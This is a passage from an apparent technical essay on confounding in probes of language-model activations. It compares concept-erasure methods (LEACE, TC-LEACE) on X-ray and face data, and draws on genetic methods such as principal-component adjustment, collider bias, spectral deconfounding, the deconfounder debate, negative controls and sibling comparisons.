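TC-LEACE also works in the original version of the example, in which the features depend only on the source and have no link to false claims within either source. The features' covariance with the false-claim label points in the same direction as their covariance with the source, so removing either covariance removes the other, and a linear probe's accuracy falls to the 60% baseline. TC-LEACE therefore removes the false association here and keeps the real one in the other version, as a correction for a confounded probe should. LEACE also removes the false association, but it distorts the real one.

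Like comparing texts within a source, the method can't help when source and concept coincide.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers were concerned with privacy, since a hospital might want to share image representations for diagnosis without revealing past treatment. The association is also a well-known problem for diagnosis, because classifiers can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

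The table gives AUROCs for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The first two rows use a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
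| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks, even though a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. The first check is a linear probe for the tube, which scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the eraser. LEACE guarantees this score on those images, so it provides no evidence about new ones. The second check compares the classifier with guessing from the diagnosis alone. Guessing "tube" for every collapsed lung gives an AUROC of 0.886, higher than the classifier's 0.804, which would wrongly suggest that the representation reveals nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

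Most of that 0.771 comes from nonlinear information, which neither eraser is designed to remove. The linear classifier reached only 0.606 after LEACE, and part of that was due to estimation error. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same images they were erasing, a linear classifier scored 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE reduced these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. So the linear leakage predicted by the proof occurs here but is small, and the damage to the task matters more than this leakage for someone training a linear probe.

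LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. Some of this drop could be desirable, because the original probe may have relied on the tube. The AUROC for distinguishing treated collapsed lungs from images with neither the condition nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For untreated collapsed lungs, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. No image in the untreated comparison had a tube, which suggests that reliance on the tube doesn't explain the whole drop. TC-LEACE brought the AUROC back up to about 0.89 for treated collapsed lungs and 0.85 for untreated ones.

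TC-LEACE needs enough examples of every combination of tube and collapsed lung, a practical weakness that would affect probes too. Only 170 images in the dataset showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were available for each fit to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among images without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

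### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

A single pair of labels can't show how the effect depends on the strength of the association. The researchers therefore repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They tested four image models on 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones.

After LEACE, linear probes again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. Classifiers given the task label still detected the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, so LEACE had left more than 90% of the original conditional leakage. As with the X-rays, most of this leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the models, a linear classifier averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 across the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations.

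The formula for the shrinking gap accurately predicted how much AUROC a linear probe would lose on comparisons across attribute groups after LEACE was applied. Its error averaged 0.002 to 0.003. A version that used only the original representations was almost as accurate, so a researcher could estimate the loss before erasing anything.

One of the hypotheses the researchers fixed in advance was that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all 85 pairs. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but not significantly, with p-values between 0.056 and 0.109 after correction for the number of tests. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so LEACE had done little damage that TC-LEACE could avoid. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably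 because it removes an extra direction. These results therefore support using TC-LEACE only when confounding is strong, and the evidence for that case from realistic data is still limited to one pair of labels in one hospital's X-rays.

### Residualisation that increased leakage

The X-ray study also tested a published privacy method that residualises the representations on the attribute. After this correction, a small neural network detected the tube among images with the same diagnosis better than it did from the uncorrected representations. The AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

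The method removes the average difference between images with and without a tube by subtracting each group's average. Most images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, so much of that difference comes from the lung. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 in images with a tube and 0.11 in the rest. After the subtraction, its value for a collapsed lung is 0.12 with a tube and 0.89 without one, so a coordinate that encoded only the diagnosis now also encodes the tube.

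The arithmetic and the cause are the same as in the example of posts and articles. The researcher has to supply the true label for each image, and the subtraction transfers that label to the result. The effect is worse here because the classifier also has access to the diagnosis. It no longer has to separate alternating values, and even a linear classifier can use the difference between 0.12 and 0.89.

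### Real effects that lie along principal components

Adjusting for ancestry can also remove real genetic effects. Populations that separated long ago may differ in variants that affect a trait, and some of those variants will correlate with the leading principal components. A regression that includes both a variant and the components then divides their shared association with the trait between them.

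In *Quantifying direct genetic signal captured by principal component adjustment*, Sotoudeh, Trejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this signal is lost for nine traits in UK Biobank. They studied 38,738 white British people who had a parent or sibling in the data, and adjusted for the parents' average component scores. People inherit their parents' variants at random, so any remaining link between a person's own component scores and a trait should reflect the person's genes and not the family's environment.

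People's own components helped predict all nine traits. For eight traits, at least one component had a significant effect after correction for multiple testing, but each of these components raised the explained variance by only 0.4% to 1.6%. The effects within families were mostly similar to those in the general population, which suggests that the components capture real genetic effects as well as confounding. One exception was the first component, whose associations with body mass index and birth weight in the population disappeared within families.

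The researchers then checked whether adjustment weakens the results that geneticists care about. A *polygenic index* adds up a person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects on a trait. Adding 40 components to the model did not significantly change the estimated effect of the index on any of the nine traits. This test would miss any signal lost when the weights were estimated, because the studies that produced them had already adjusted for ancestry. But estimates for individual variants within families were nearly identical with and without the components, which makes a large loss unlikely.

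Sotoudeh and colleagues note that the loss can be larger for variants whose frequency differs greatly between populations, such as the one near the lactase gene. They also warn that their results may not apply to more diverse samples.

Removing leading components is riskier with activations than with genetic data. Height depends on thousands of variants, most of which correlate only weakly with any leading component. But a concept can lie almost entirely along one component of the activations, and removing that component then removes the concept.

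### Adjusting for a consequence

All the corrections so far assume that the variable to remove is a confounder. But geneticists sometimes adjust for a variable that the variants influence. In a study of waist-to-hip ratio, for example, they may adjust for body mass index (BMI) to find variants that affect where people store fat rather than how much they have.

This produces a predictable bias. When all variables are on a standard scale and each variant has a small effect, the adjusted effect of a variant on the trait is

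b_adjusted = b_trait − r × b_covariate

Here b_trait and b_covariate are the variant's effects on the trait and on the covariate, and r is the correlation between trait and covariate. Suppose a variant raises BMI by 0.1 standard deviations and doesn't affect waist-to-hip ratio, and r is 0.5. After adjustment, the variant will seem to lower waist-to-hip ratio by 0.05 standard deviations. Among people with the same BMI, the variant accounts for part of carriers' BMI, so on average they have less of the other causes that raise both measures. This is collider bias, which can also arise when researchers adjust for unnecessary principal components.

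Day, Loh and colleagues (2016) deliberately produced collider bias in *A Robust Example of Collider Bias in a Genetic Association Study*. They tested whether variants outside the sex chromosomes were associated with being male, a biologically implausible association, and found none that were among 142,630 people in UK Biobank. After they adjusted for height, which depends on both sex and genes, 222 of 694 variants known to affect height had a genome-wide significant association with sex. For one of these variants, the p-value fell from 0.99 to 3 × 10⁻³⁴. Men are taller on average, so a woman who is as tall as a given man is likely to have more height-increasing alleles than he does.

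The bias is not always this harmful. Winkler, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *A joint view on genetic variants for adiposity differentiates subtypes*, examined 53 variants that earlier research had linked to waist-to-hip ratio after adjusting for BMI. All 53 were also associated with waist-to-hip ratio without the adjustment, both in the original data and in UK Biobank, so none was a pure artefact. However, 24 also affected BMI in the opposite direction, which would have exaggerated their adjusted effects. They also used the formula, which they credit to Aschard and colleagues (2015), to calculate the unadjusted effects. In UK Biobank, these had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects they measured directly.

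Geneticists can often undo the bias by measuring a variant's effect on the covariate separately and adding r × b_covariate back. *Multivariable MR Can Mitigate Bias in Two‐Sample MR Using Covariable‐Adjusted Summary Associations* (Gilbody, Borges and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related correction for studies that use variants to estimate how a risk factor affects an outcome. For diseases, *Conditional-prevalence correction for liability-scale analyses of covariate-adjusted binary GWAS* (Chen, 2026) derives how to convert corrected estimates to a scale of underlying susceptibility.

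The bias is hard to notice without such a calculation. An earlier version of *Adjusting for principal components can induce spurious associations in genome-wide association studies*, by Grinde and colleagues, found in simulations that the inflation factor λ did not reflect false associations from collider bias. These associations affect only a few variants, so the median test statistic, on which λ is based, hardly changes.

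### When an erased concept is a consequence

If a variable depends on the concept a probe is looking for, removing the variable also removes part of what the probe should find. An outlet's identity doesn't depend on whether one of its articles contains a false claim, so it can be a true confounder. The same is usually true of a text's language and date. But the length of a model's response can depend on the concept, because the model writes the response after reading the text. If deductive questions lead to longer answers, for example, response length is partly a consequence of the reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues included response length among the variables they subtracted from their activations.

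Removing the confounder can also create a false association. Suppose response length has a correlation of 0.5 with the deduction label and 0.3 with a feature that responds to bullet points, and bullet points are unrelated to deduction. After adjusting both for response length, the feature and the label have a correlation of −0.18. With 2,000 texts, that gives a chi-squared of about 66, far above the genome-wide threshold of 30, so the feature wrongly appears to detect the absence of deduction.

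This calculation adjusts both the label and the feature, as EIGENSTRAT does. Subtracting response length from the activations alone has a similar effect, because the corrected feature then partly measures short responses, which are less common for deductive questions.

To decide which candidates to remove, it can help to imagine changing only the concept in a text, for example by replacing "Paris is the capital of France" with "Lyon is the capital of France". The source, language and layout stay the same, so it is reasonable to remove them. The model's confidence and the correctness of its answer might change, so removing them is risky. Some cases remain unclear, such as sentiment. It would be partly a consequence of falsehood if people write false claims more emotionally to get attention, but not if some websites just publish more false claims and more emotional text. A researcher can't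 tell which explanation is right from the labels alone.

Choosing which texts to study can have the same effect as adjusting for a consequence. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* gives the example of adolescents whom doctors refer for depression treatment if they have either a high genetic risk or a high environmental risk. Even if the two risks are unrelated in the population, every referred adolescent with a low genetic risk must have a high environmental one. A dataset of only refused prompts could have the same flaw. If a model refuses prompts that are either harmful or oddly formatted, all the harmless prompts in the dataset will have odd formatting, and a probe for harm can succeed by recognising the format. Adding prompts that the model answered would weaken this association, or remove it if harm and format are unrelated among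 prompts in general.

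## What breaks when the confounder has not been measured?

Subtracting or erasing a confounder requires labels for it on at least some of the texts. Often no labels exist because nobody has thought of the confounder yet. Researchers found several confounders in published probes only after the probes were published.

Suppose a researcher with the two-source example has lost the record of which texts are forum posts. The researcher now has only the pooled result, in which 52% of the texts with the active feature contain a false claim, against 28% of the rest. A single source in which the feature really does respond to false claims could produce the same numbers, and a larger sample would only estimate them more precisely. To tell confounding by source from a real response to false claims, the researcher has to assume something beyond the data. The methods in this section differ mainly in what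 they assume.

### Why the data reveal only a sum

Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models*, state the problem for linear regression. In terms of texts, their model is:

Y = Xβ + Hδ + ν

X = HΓ + E

X holds the features of every text, Y the concept labels and H the hidden confounders. Γ and δ describe how the confounders affect the features and the labels, and E and ν are the remaining variation. The researcher wants to estimate β. Activations don't cause labels, so for a probe β is the association between features and labels that would remain among texts with the same values of H.

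A regression has access to X and Y but not to H. The features carry some information about H, so the regression uses them to predict the confounders' contribution, Hδ. Let Xb be the best linear prediction of Hδ from X. Its weights are b = Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, and the first equation becomes:

Y = X(β + b) + ε

The new error ε is uncorrelated with X, so with unlimited data a regression recovers β + b exactly. It cannot separate the real effect β from the bias b. If the sum is 0.12, for example, the data fit equally well whether all of it is real effect or all of it is bias.

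The size of b depends on how many features the confounder affects. In the two-source example, each source-related feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the source, and false claims are 40 percentage points more common in forum posts. None of the features is related to false claims within a source, so β is zero and any weight is bias. The table gives the weight as the change in the predicted probability of a false claim per standard deviation increase in a feature.

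| Features that respond to the source | False weight on each | Share of the source's variance they predict together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.015 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 99.8% |

*Dense confounding* is the condition that a hidden confounder affects many of the measured features, each a little. As the confounder affects more features, the false weight on each one approaches zero. If the condition holds, a researcher can treat large weights as real and tiny ones as bias.

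The last column shows a problem for probes, though. With 1,000 features, the individual weights are almost right, but the full probe adds up 1,000 small errors in the same direction and predicts the source nearly perfectly. The tiny weights therefore matter to anyone who uses the probe's total score, even though a geneticist looking for the variants that matter can ignore them.

### The trim transform

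Ćevid and colleagues use this difference between large and small weights in three steps:

1. **Decompose the data.** They write X as UDVᵀ, where D contains the *singular values*. Each one measures how much the data vary along one principal component.
2. **Cap the large values.** They replace every singular value above the median with the median. They apply the same rescaling to Y, so that the two still correspond.
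3. **Fit a sparse regression.** They run the Lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets most of them to zero.

Dense confounders create large components, so most of Xb lies along the components that the second step shrinks. A real effect that involves only a few features is not especially likely to lie along them, so most of it remains. Component adjustment would set the first few singular values to zero, which requires choosing how many, while the trim transform doesn't require that choice. A related method called Lava replaces the trim transform's cap on singular values with a smooth curve, and it weights the components in the same form as a mixed model.

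The method needs β to be sparse, meaning only a few features have real effects, and every hidden confounder to be dense, meaning it affects many features. Under these and some technical conditions, with at least as many features as samples, Ćevid and colleagues prove that the error in β shrinks as fast as the Lasso's error would without confounding. The density condition is essential because a confounder that affects just one feature gives that feature a large false weight that can't be distinguished from a real effect.

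In simulations with 200 samples, 600 features, six confounders and five real effects, the trim transform gave much more accurate weights than the plain Lasso. Removing exactly six components also worked well, but removing the wrong number, especially too few, did clearly worse. Without confounding, the trim transform was almost as accurate as the plain Lasso.

They also tried the trim transform on the activity of 14,713 genes in 491 samples of human muscle, where 65 measured covariates could stand in for the hidden confounders. They predicted one gene's activity from the others, with and without first subtracting the effects of some covariates. In one example, the plain Lasso chose almost entirely different genes after the subtraction, while the trim transform's choices overlapped much more. Averages over 500 target genes showed the same pattern. This shows that the trim transform is more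 stable under confounding, but nobody knew which genes had real effects, so the test couldn't check whether it chose the right ones.

Researchers usually set the strength of the Lasso's penalty by checking predictions on held-out data. But β + b predicts held-out data from the same sources better than β does, so this procedure favours a penalty that is too weak and lets some of the bias back in. Choosing a probe by its held-out accuracy has the same flaw.

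### Extensions to nonlinear models

*Spectral Deconfounding for High-Dimensional Sparse Additive Models* (Scheidegger, Guo and Bühlmann, 2024) proved that the approach also works when the label depends on a sum of curves, one for each relevant feature. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann, 2025) extended the approach to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

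An ordinary tree splits the data into groups and predicts each group's average. Ulmer and colleagues instead choose the splits that most reduce the squared error after the trim transform. Because the transform mixes the samples, the tree has to fit all the groups' predictions jointly after every split.

Ulmer and colleagues simulated a dataset with 500 features, four of which had real effects, and 20 hidden confounders. Their new forest ranked those four features highest, while an ordinary forest ranked the best of them 134th. They then varied how many features the confounders affected. Once the confounders affected about 200 features, the new forest did about as well as it would have without confounding. When the confounders affected fewer features, it did worse, but still better than an ordinary forest.

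Their test on real data used 382 genes in 11,485 cells. They added artificial confounding of increasing strength and measured how much each forest's predictions changed. The ordinary forest's predictions changed far more. But the added confounder was linear and affected every gene, as the method assumes, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of confounders.

### Sparse effects and dense confounding in activations

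In raw activations, both conditions can fail at once. A concept is often spread over thousands of coordinates, while a format confounder, such as a token that marks a bullet point, might be confined to a few directions. If three coordinates record the bullet points, each can get a false weight of about 0.07, as in the table, while the concept's weight on any one coordinate is tiny. The Lasso would then keep the three format coordinates and discard the concept, which is the opposite of what it should do. The equation Y = X(β + b) + ε does not imply that the sparse part is the real one. That assumption is reasonable for some traits in genetics but often a bad one for raw activations.

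Learned features are a better match, since a sparse autoencoder tries to describe each text with a few active features. Tiwari and colleagues found some evidence that a few features can matter a lot, as removing 16 of a model's 16,384 features changed some of its true-or-false answers. This is only weak evidence for sparsity, because most answers stayed the same and the test measured what the model uses, not where it encodes the concept.

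Whether confounding is dense among learned features depends on the confounder. Language or source could plausibly affect hundreds of features. In the simple case behind the table, the false weight depends on the number of affected features, not their share of the total, so 5% of 16,384 could be enough. A single format token might activate only two or three features, and the method would report their false associations as real.

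The guarantee is also weaker when texts outnumber features, as they often do in probing. Part of the error then depends on the number of features, and adding texts can't reduce it. If texts outnumber coordinates, the trim transform doesn't change an ordinary least-squares probe, so it only matters in combination with a penalty such as the Lasso's. A mixed model leaves the probe unchanged for the same reason.

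No published study seems to have tested the trim transform on a language model's activations. It would be fairly easy to try it on learned features, using a dataset whose source labels are known but hidden during fitting.

### The deconfounder

The trim transform never estimates the hidden confounder. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2019) introduced a more ambitious method, the *deconfounder*, which estimates hidden confounders from the correlations among many possible causes.

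Their running example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because action films use certain actors and also earn more. Even if nobody recorded the genre, actors who often appear together give it away. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a *factor model* to the casts. It gives every film a few hidden numbers, chosen so that actors' appearances are independent of one another among films with the same numbers.
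2. Check the model by hiding part of each cast and comparing the model's predictions with the real entries.
3. Treat the hidden numbers as a measured confounder, and adjust for them in a regression of revenue on the cast.

The argument for it is that if the hidden numbers missed a confounder that affects several actors, those actors' appearances would still be correlated, and the check in the second step would fail. The check can't detect a confounder that affects only one actor, so Wang and Blei assume there are none. They also assume *overlap*, which means that every cast remains possible whatever the hidden numbers are. They describe component adjustment and mixed models in genetics as variants of the same method.

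D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that these ingredients are not enough. The proof considers two cases:

- **The causes leave some doubt about the confounder.** The data then show how the causes relate to the outcome, and the factor model shows how they relate to the confounder. But neither shows how the confounder and the outcome go together among cases with the same causes, and the size of the real effect depends on that.
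- **The causes determine the confounder exactly.** Then overlap fails. If the features always reveal whether a text is a forum post, no newspaper article has a forum post's features, and there is nothing to compare.

Researchers can't determine the effects without assuming a particular mathematical form for the outcome, except in the trivial case where confounding makes no difference. Even assuming a form doesn't always help. In a linear example, D'Amour found that effects with the opposite sign and effects almost twice the true size fit the same data equally well.

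In practice, arbitrary settings can therefore determine the estimate. D'Amour simulated 15,000 cases with six causes and added a very weak penalty to the fit. Changing the penalty could move the estimate anywhere in the range consistent with the data.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected to the central argument because making the causes independent of one another concerns only the causes and can't guarantee that no confounder links them to the outcome. They also pointed out that the method goes wrong if the causes affect one another, because the hidden numbers may then absorb part of a real effect. Features from different layers of a network would have this problem, since earlier layers feed into later ones.

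A later paper, *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Applied to texts, the example has two features that are each active in half of the texts, independently of each other, and a hidden property that is present exactly when only one of them is active. Because the features are independent, there is no correlation between them for a factor model to explain. Each feature on its own is also independent of the hidden property, but the two together determine it completely.

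In a 2019 reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei reject the charge of a foundational error. Their theorems require the causes to *pinpoint* the hidden numbers, which happens as the number of causes grows without limit while the hidden numbers stay few. They argue that this requirement prevents the hidden numbers from capturing anything related to a single cause. They accept that the method increases the variance of the estimates and advise against using it when causes affect one another. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), they add that the counterexamples don't satisfy the required assumptions.

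*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) shows that the conditions this defence relies on also make the deconfounder unnecessary. Pinpointing requires every confounder to affect an unlimited number of causes, strongly enough that its total effect on them keeps growing. This is close to dense confounding, where the bias in each weight of an ordinary regression goes to zero without any correction, as the table above shows. In D'Amour's linear example, by contrast, the confounder's effect on each cause gets weaker as causes are added, and the ambiguity never goes away.

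The inferred confounder is a function of the causes, so it adds no information to a regression that already contains all of them. Likewise, a source label inferred from a text's activations can't add information to a flexible probe that already uses those activations. The label can only help if something restricts the probe, such as a penalty or a rule that it tests one feature at a time.

Grimmer and colleagues repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method reliably beat the other. Both methods gave absurd results on the film data. They estimated that Stan Lee, the comics writer who appears in Marvel films for about 200 seconds in total, multiplied revenue more than eightfold and contributed $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each film's budget, a measured confounder, gave far more reasonable estimates.

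This kind of adjustment works as well as it does in genetics because, as Ogburn and colleagues explain, ancestry leaves the same pattern of relatedness in all the variants and in the trait, so a researcher can learn the pattern from the variants alone. Text sources might also leave a shared pattern when they affect most of the features. But geneticists know in advance that ancestry is present and how inheritance spreads it, while no comparable theory describes the hidden structure of a text collection.

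More recent work mostly accepts the criticism and adds assumptions. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, point out that a very flexible factor model can copy the causes, which leaves no variation to compare. They favour models with a few factors that each affect several causes. Where the confounder and the causes are too entangled in some directions, they estimate only the effects that lie outside those directions. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) still describes deconfounder methods as generally lacking guarantees that hold without assuming a specific mathematical form.

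*Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that at least half of the confounded causes have no real effect, without requiring us to know which. Suppose five features respond equally to a hidden source, and a regression gives them weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. If most of them have no real effect, the bias must be 0.05, and the fifth feature has a real effect of 0.15. This assumption could suit learned features, but it would fail for a concept spread over most of the raw coordinates, as the trim transform does.

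### Surrogate variables and negative controls

Researchers who measure gene activity have long dealt with hidden confounders such as laboratory batches, which can shift the measurements of thousands of genes at once. In 2007, Leek and Storey introduced *surrogate variable analysis*, which looks for these confounders in the variation that the variable of interest doesn't explain.

For a probe, the researcher would first subtract from each feature the part that the concept label predicts, then find the leading components of the remainder. These components are uncorrelated with the label, but a confounder should be correlated with it, so the researcher finds the features that correlate most strongly with each component and recomputes the component from their original values. In the two-source example, the label predicts only 17% of the variance in the source, so most of it stays in the remainder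 and the method could find it. The method would also pick up topic or anything else that varies a lot, and if the labels are noisy, it might pick up the concept too.

*Negative controls* rely on outside knowledge instead. A negative control is a variable that the confounder affects but that has no link of its own to the association under study. In 2012, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed proposed using control genes, which are genes known not to respond to the experimental condition. If the control genes vary together, the cause must be something other than the condition, such as the batch in which the samples were processed, and the researcher can adjust for it.

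Activations from early in a text may be able to stand in for an unmeasured confounder. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can't depend on later tokens. Suppose every text opens with a greeting or a headline and makes its claim afterwards. If the activations on the opening still predict whether the claim is false, the information must come from the source, topic or style. A researcher could compute the leading components of these activations and use them as controls for a probe that reads the end of the text. This would miss confounders that appear later, such as length. It could also remove some of the signal the probe is meant to detect, if people who make false claims choose different openings because of what they are about to say.

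A single imperfect control removes only part of the confounding. In the two-source example, if a control identifies a text's source correctly 90% of the time, comparing texts with the same control value would still leave 36% of the false covariance between feature and label.

Two imperfect controls can do much better. Suppose a second control is also right 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the source is the only link between the feature and the label, their covariance should be:

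Cov(feature, label) = Cov(feature, control 1) × Cov(label, control 2) / Cov(control 1, control 2)

With all variables coded as 0 or 1, the right side is 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.06. The observed covariance is also 0.06, so the source explains all of the covariance. However, neither control identifies the source reliably.

D'Amour recommends this approach. Adding two controls to the simulation with 15,000 cases made the estimate almost insensitive to the weak penalty, though it still varied considerably from run to run. But the first control must have no relation to the feature except through the confounder, and the second must have no relation to the label except through the confounder. Miao and colleagues add that a control needs at least as many distinct values as the confounder, so a yes-or-no control can't represent five sources. Researchers also can't confirm from the data that a control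 is valid. The case for the early activations rests on how the model computes them, which a researcher can at least verify.

### Structure too fine for the leading components

Principal components in genetics also have a limit that doesn't depend on this theory. They are usually computed from common variants, which are mostly old, so they poorly capture population structure that arose recently.

Zaidi and Mathieson (2020), in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*, simulated 9,000 people in a six-by-six grid of local populations. In one version the populations had always been separate, and in the other they had separated only 100 generations ago. The overall genetic difference between populations was the same in both and matched that in UK Biobank. In the first version, 100 components of common variants explained 50% of the variance in the first component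 of rare variants, compared with 3% in the second.

The researchers then ran a GWAS on a trait with no genetic causes at all:

| Environment's effect on the trait | Population structure | 100 components of common variants | 100 components of rare variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes gradually across the grid | Old | Largely corrects | Largely corrects |
| Changes gradually across the grid | Recent | Fails to correct | Corrects |
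| Limited to one local population | Old or recent | Fails to correct fully | Fails to correct fully |

Mixed models based on common variants did no better when the structure was recent. The last row is the most worrying for probes because a local effect inflates the statistics of only the few variants concentrated where it occurs, so the inflation factor λ looks normal. In a version modelled on England and Wales, the bias from gradual effects persisted in Cornwall even after adjusting for rare-variant components, because the sample included only 17 people from there. Sampling every region equally removed this bias.

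A dataset of texts can easily have structure this fine. Suppose 40 of 10,000 prompts come from one template and all 40 have the label "harmful". The leading components might capture language and broad format but would hardly reflect the template. A learned feature that responds to the template would look like a rare but very reliable sign of harm.

Geneticists have responded by measuring recent relatedness directly. Two people who share a recent ancestor often have long identical stretches of DNA. Kenny and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral component approach leveraging identity-by-descent graphs to address recent population structure*, link people who share such stretches in a network and compute components from it. In their simulations, these *spectral components* explained more than 90% of the fine-scale structure, while ordinary components explained less than 5%. In about 420,000 people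 from UK Biobank, spectral components reduced inflation for an environmentally driven trait by 12% compared with ordinary components. In one analysis of rare variants, inflation fell from 7.6 to 1.2. The 12% reduction is much smaller than the simulations might suggest, but it comes from real data, where nobody knows the true structure.

The same idea applies to text, because prompts from one template share long runs of identical words, much as relatives share long stretches of DNA. A researcher could link prompts that share, say, ten consecutive words and look for tightly connected clusters. This method needs no source labels, and because it doesn't use the activations, it avoids the circularity of inferring the source from the representation being tested. It would miss prompts whose shared template had been paraphrased.

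### Inferring the groups

Machine-learning researchers face a version of this problem when a classifier relies on a shortcut and nobody has labelled which examples contain it. One common approach is to train a classifier, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give those examples more weight when training a second classifier. Researchers hope the first classifier learns the shortcut, so that its mistakes are the examples where the shortcut fails.

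A small example shows why this can't work in general. In a set of 1,000 texts, half contain false claims. Feature F matches the label in 90% of the texts and feature G in 80%, and their mismatches are independent. The first classifier uses F and gets 100 texts wrong. If those texts count ten times as much in the second round, G becomes the better predictor, so the second classifier uses G.

If F tracks the source and G tracks falsehood, the procedure gives the right result. If instead F tracks falsehood, G tracks the source, and the 10% of mismatches are labelling errors, it replaces the concept with the confounder. The 1,000 texts are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these texts must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. The approach therefore depends on the assumption that classifiers learn shortcuts first.

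Grouping texts by the similarity of their representations assumes instead that the confounder is the most visible difference between texts. If the concept being studied is truth or sentiment, the groups could just as well reflect that concept. Fan and colleagues improved their results by erasing known confounder labels from document embeddings, but automatically generated labels didn't help.

Even a few real labels would help more than a better algorithm. For F and G, a researcher could look up the source of 50 texts and see which feature correlates with it.

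### How strong would the confounder have to be?

When no assumption seems safe, a researcher can ask how strong a hidden confounder must be to explain a result. D'Amour suggests this kind of *sensitivity analysis* as an alternative to a single estimate, and Raykov and colleagues trace early versions of it in epidemiology to the 1950s.

In the two-source example, the false gap of 24 percentage points was the product of two differences between the sources, one in how often the feature is active and one in how common false claims are. Suppose the sources are unknown, but they split the texts in half and the feature is active on half of all texts. Neither difference can exceed 100 points, so each must be at least 24 points to explain the whole gap.

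Knowledge about the texts can tighten this bound. If the researcher has good reason to think that false claims are at most 10 points more common in one half than in the other, the hidden source can explain at most 10 points of the 24-point gap, even if the feature identifies that source perfectly. The same source could explain all of an 8-point gap.

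## Why do geneticists compare siblings, and what is the equivalent for a probe?

The corrections described so far need either a label for the confounder or an assumption about how it affects the data. Geneticists can avoid both by comparing full siblings. Siblings have the same ancestry, so ancestry can't explain why one is taller than the other. These comparisons became much more important after 2019, when a well-known finding about height turned out to depend on stratification that the standard corrections had missed.

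### The height reversal

Researchers can compute the average polygenic index, also called a *polygenic score*, of a population from its allele frequencies and the estimated effects of the variants. From 2012, several groups did this for height in Europe. Most took their effect estimates from the GIANT consortium. By 2014, GIANT had combined 79 studies with a total of 253,288 people, and each study had adjusted for principal components. Average scores rose from south to north more steeply than genetic drift could explain, and the groups concluded that natural selection was responsible.

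The evidence looked very strong. *Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) recounts that estimates from about 17,500 pairs of siblings gave the same result, and that one analysis reported a p-value of 10⁻⁷⁴ for selection.

Two teams then repeated the work with effect estimates from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank. They published their results in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* and *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019), respectively. Sohail, Maier and colleagues used Q_x, a statistic that measures how much average scores differ between populations. For their 19 European populations, drift alone would give a value of about 18.

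| Source of the effect estimates | Q_x, variants with p below 0.01 | Q_x, genome-wide significant variants |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 1,100 | 48 |
| UK Biobank | 64 | 33 |
| Siblings in UK Biobank | Not significant | Not significant |

Evidence for selection within Britain also weakened. It came from the *singleton density score*, which uses a shortage of new mutations around an allele as a sign that the allele has recently become more common. The correlation between this score and the strength of a variant's association with height was 0.078 with GIANT's estimates, but only about 0.01 in magnitude and no longer significant with UK Biobank's.

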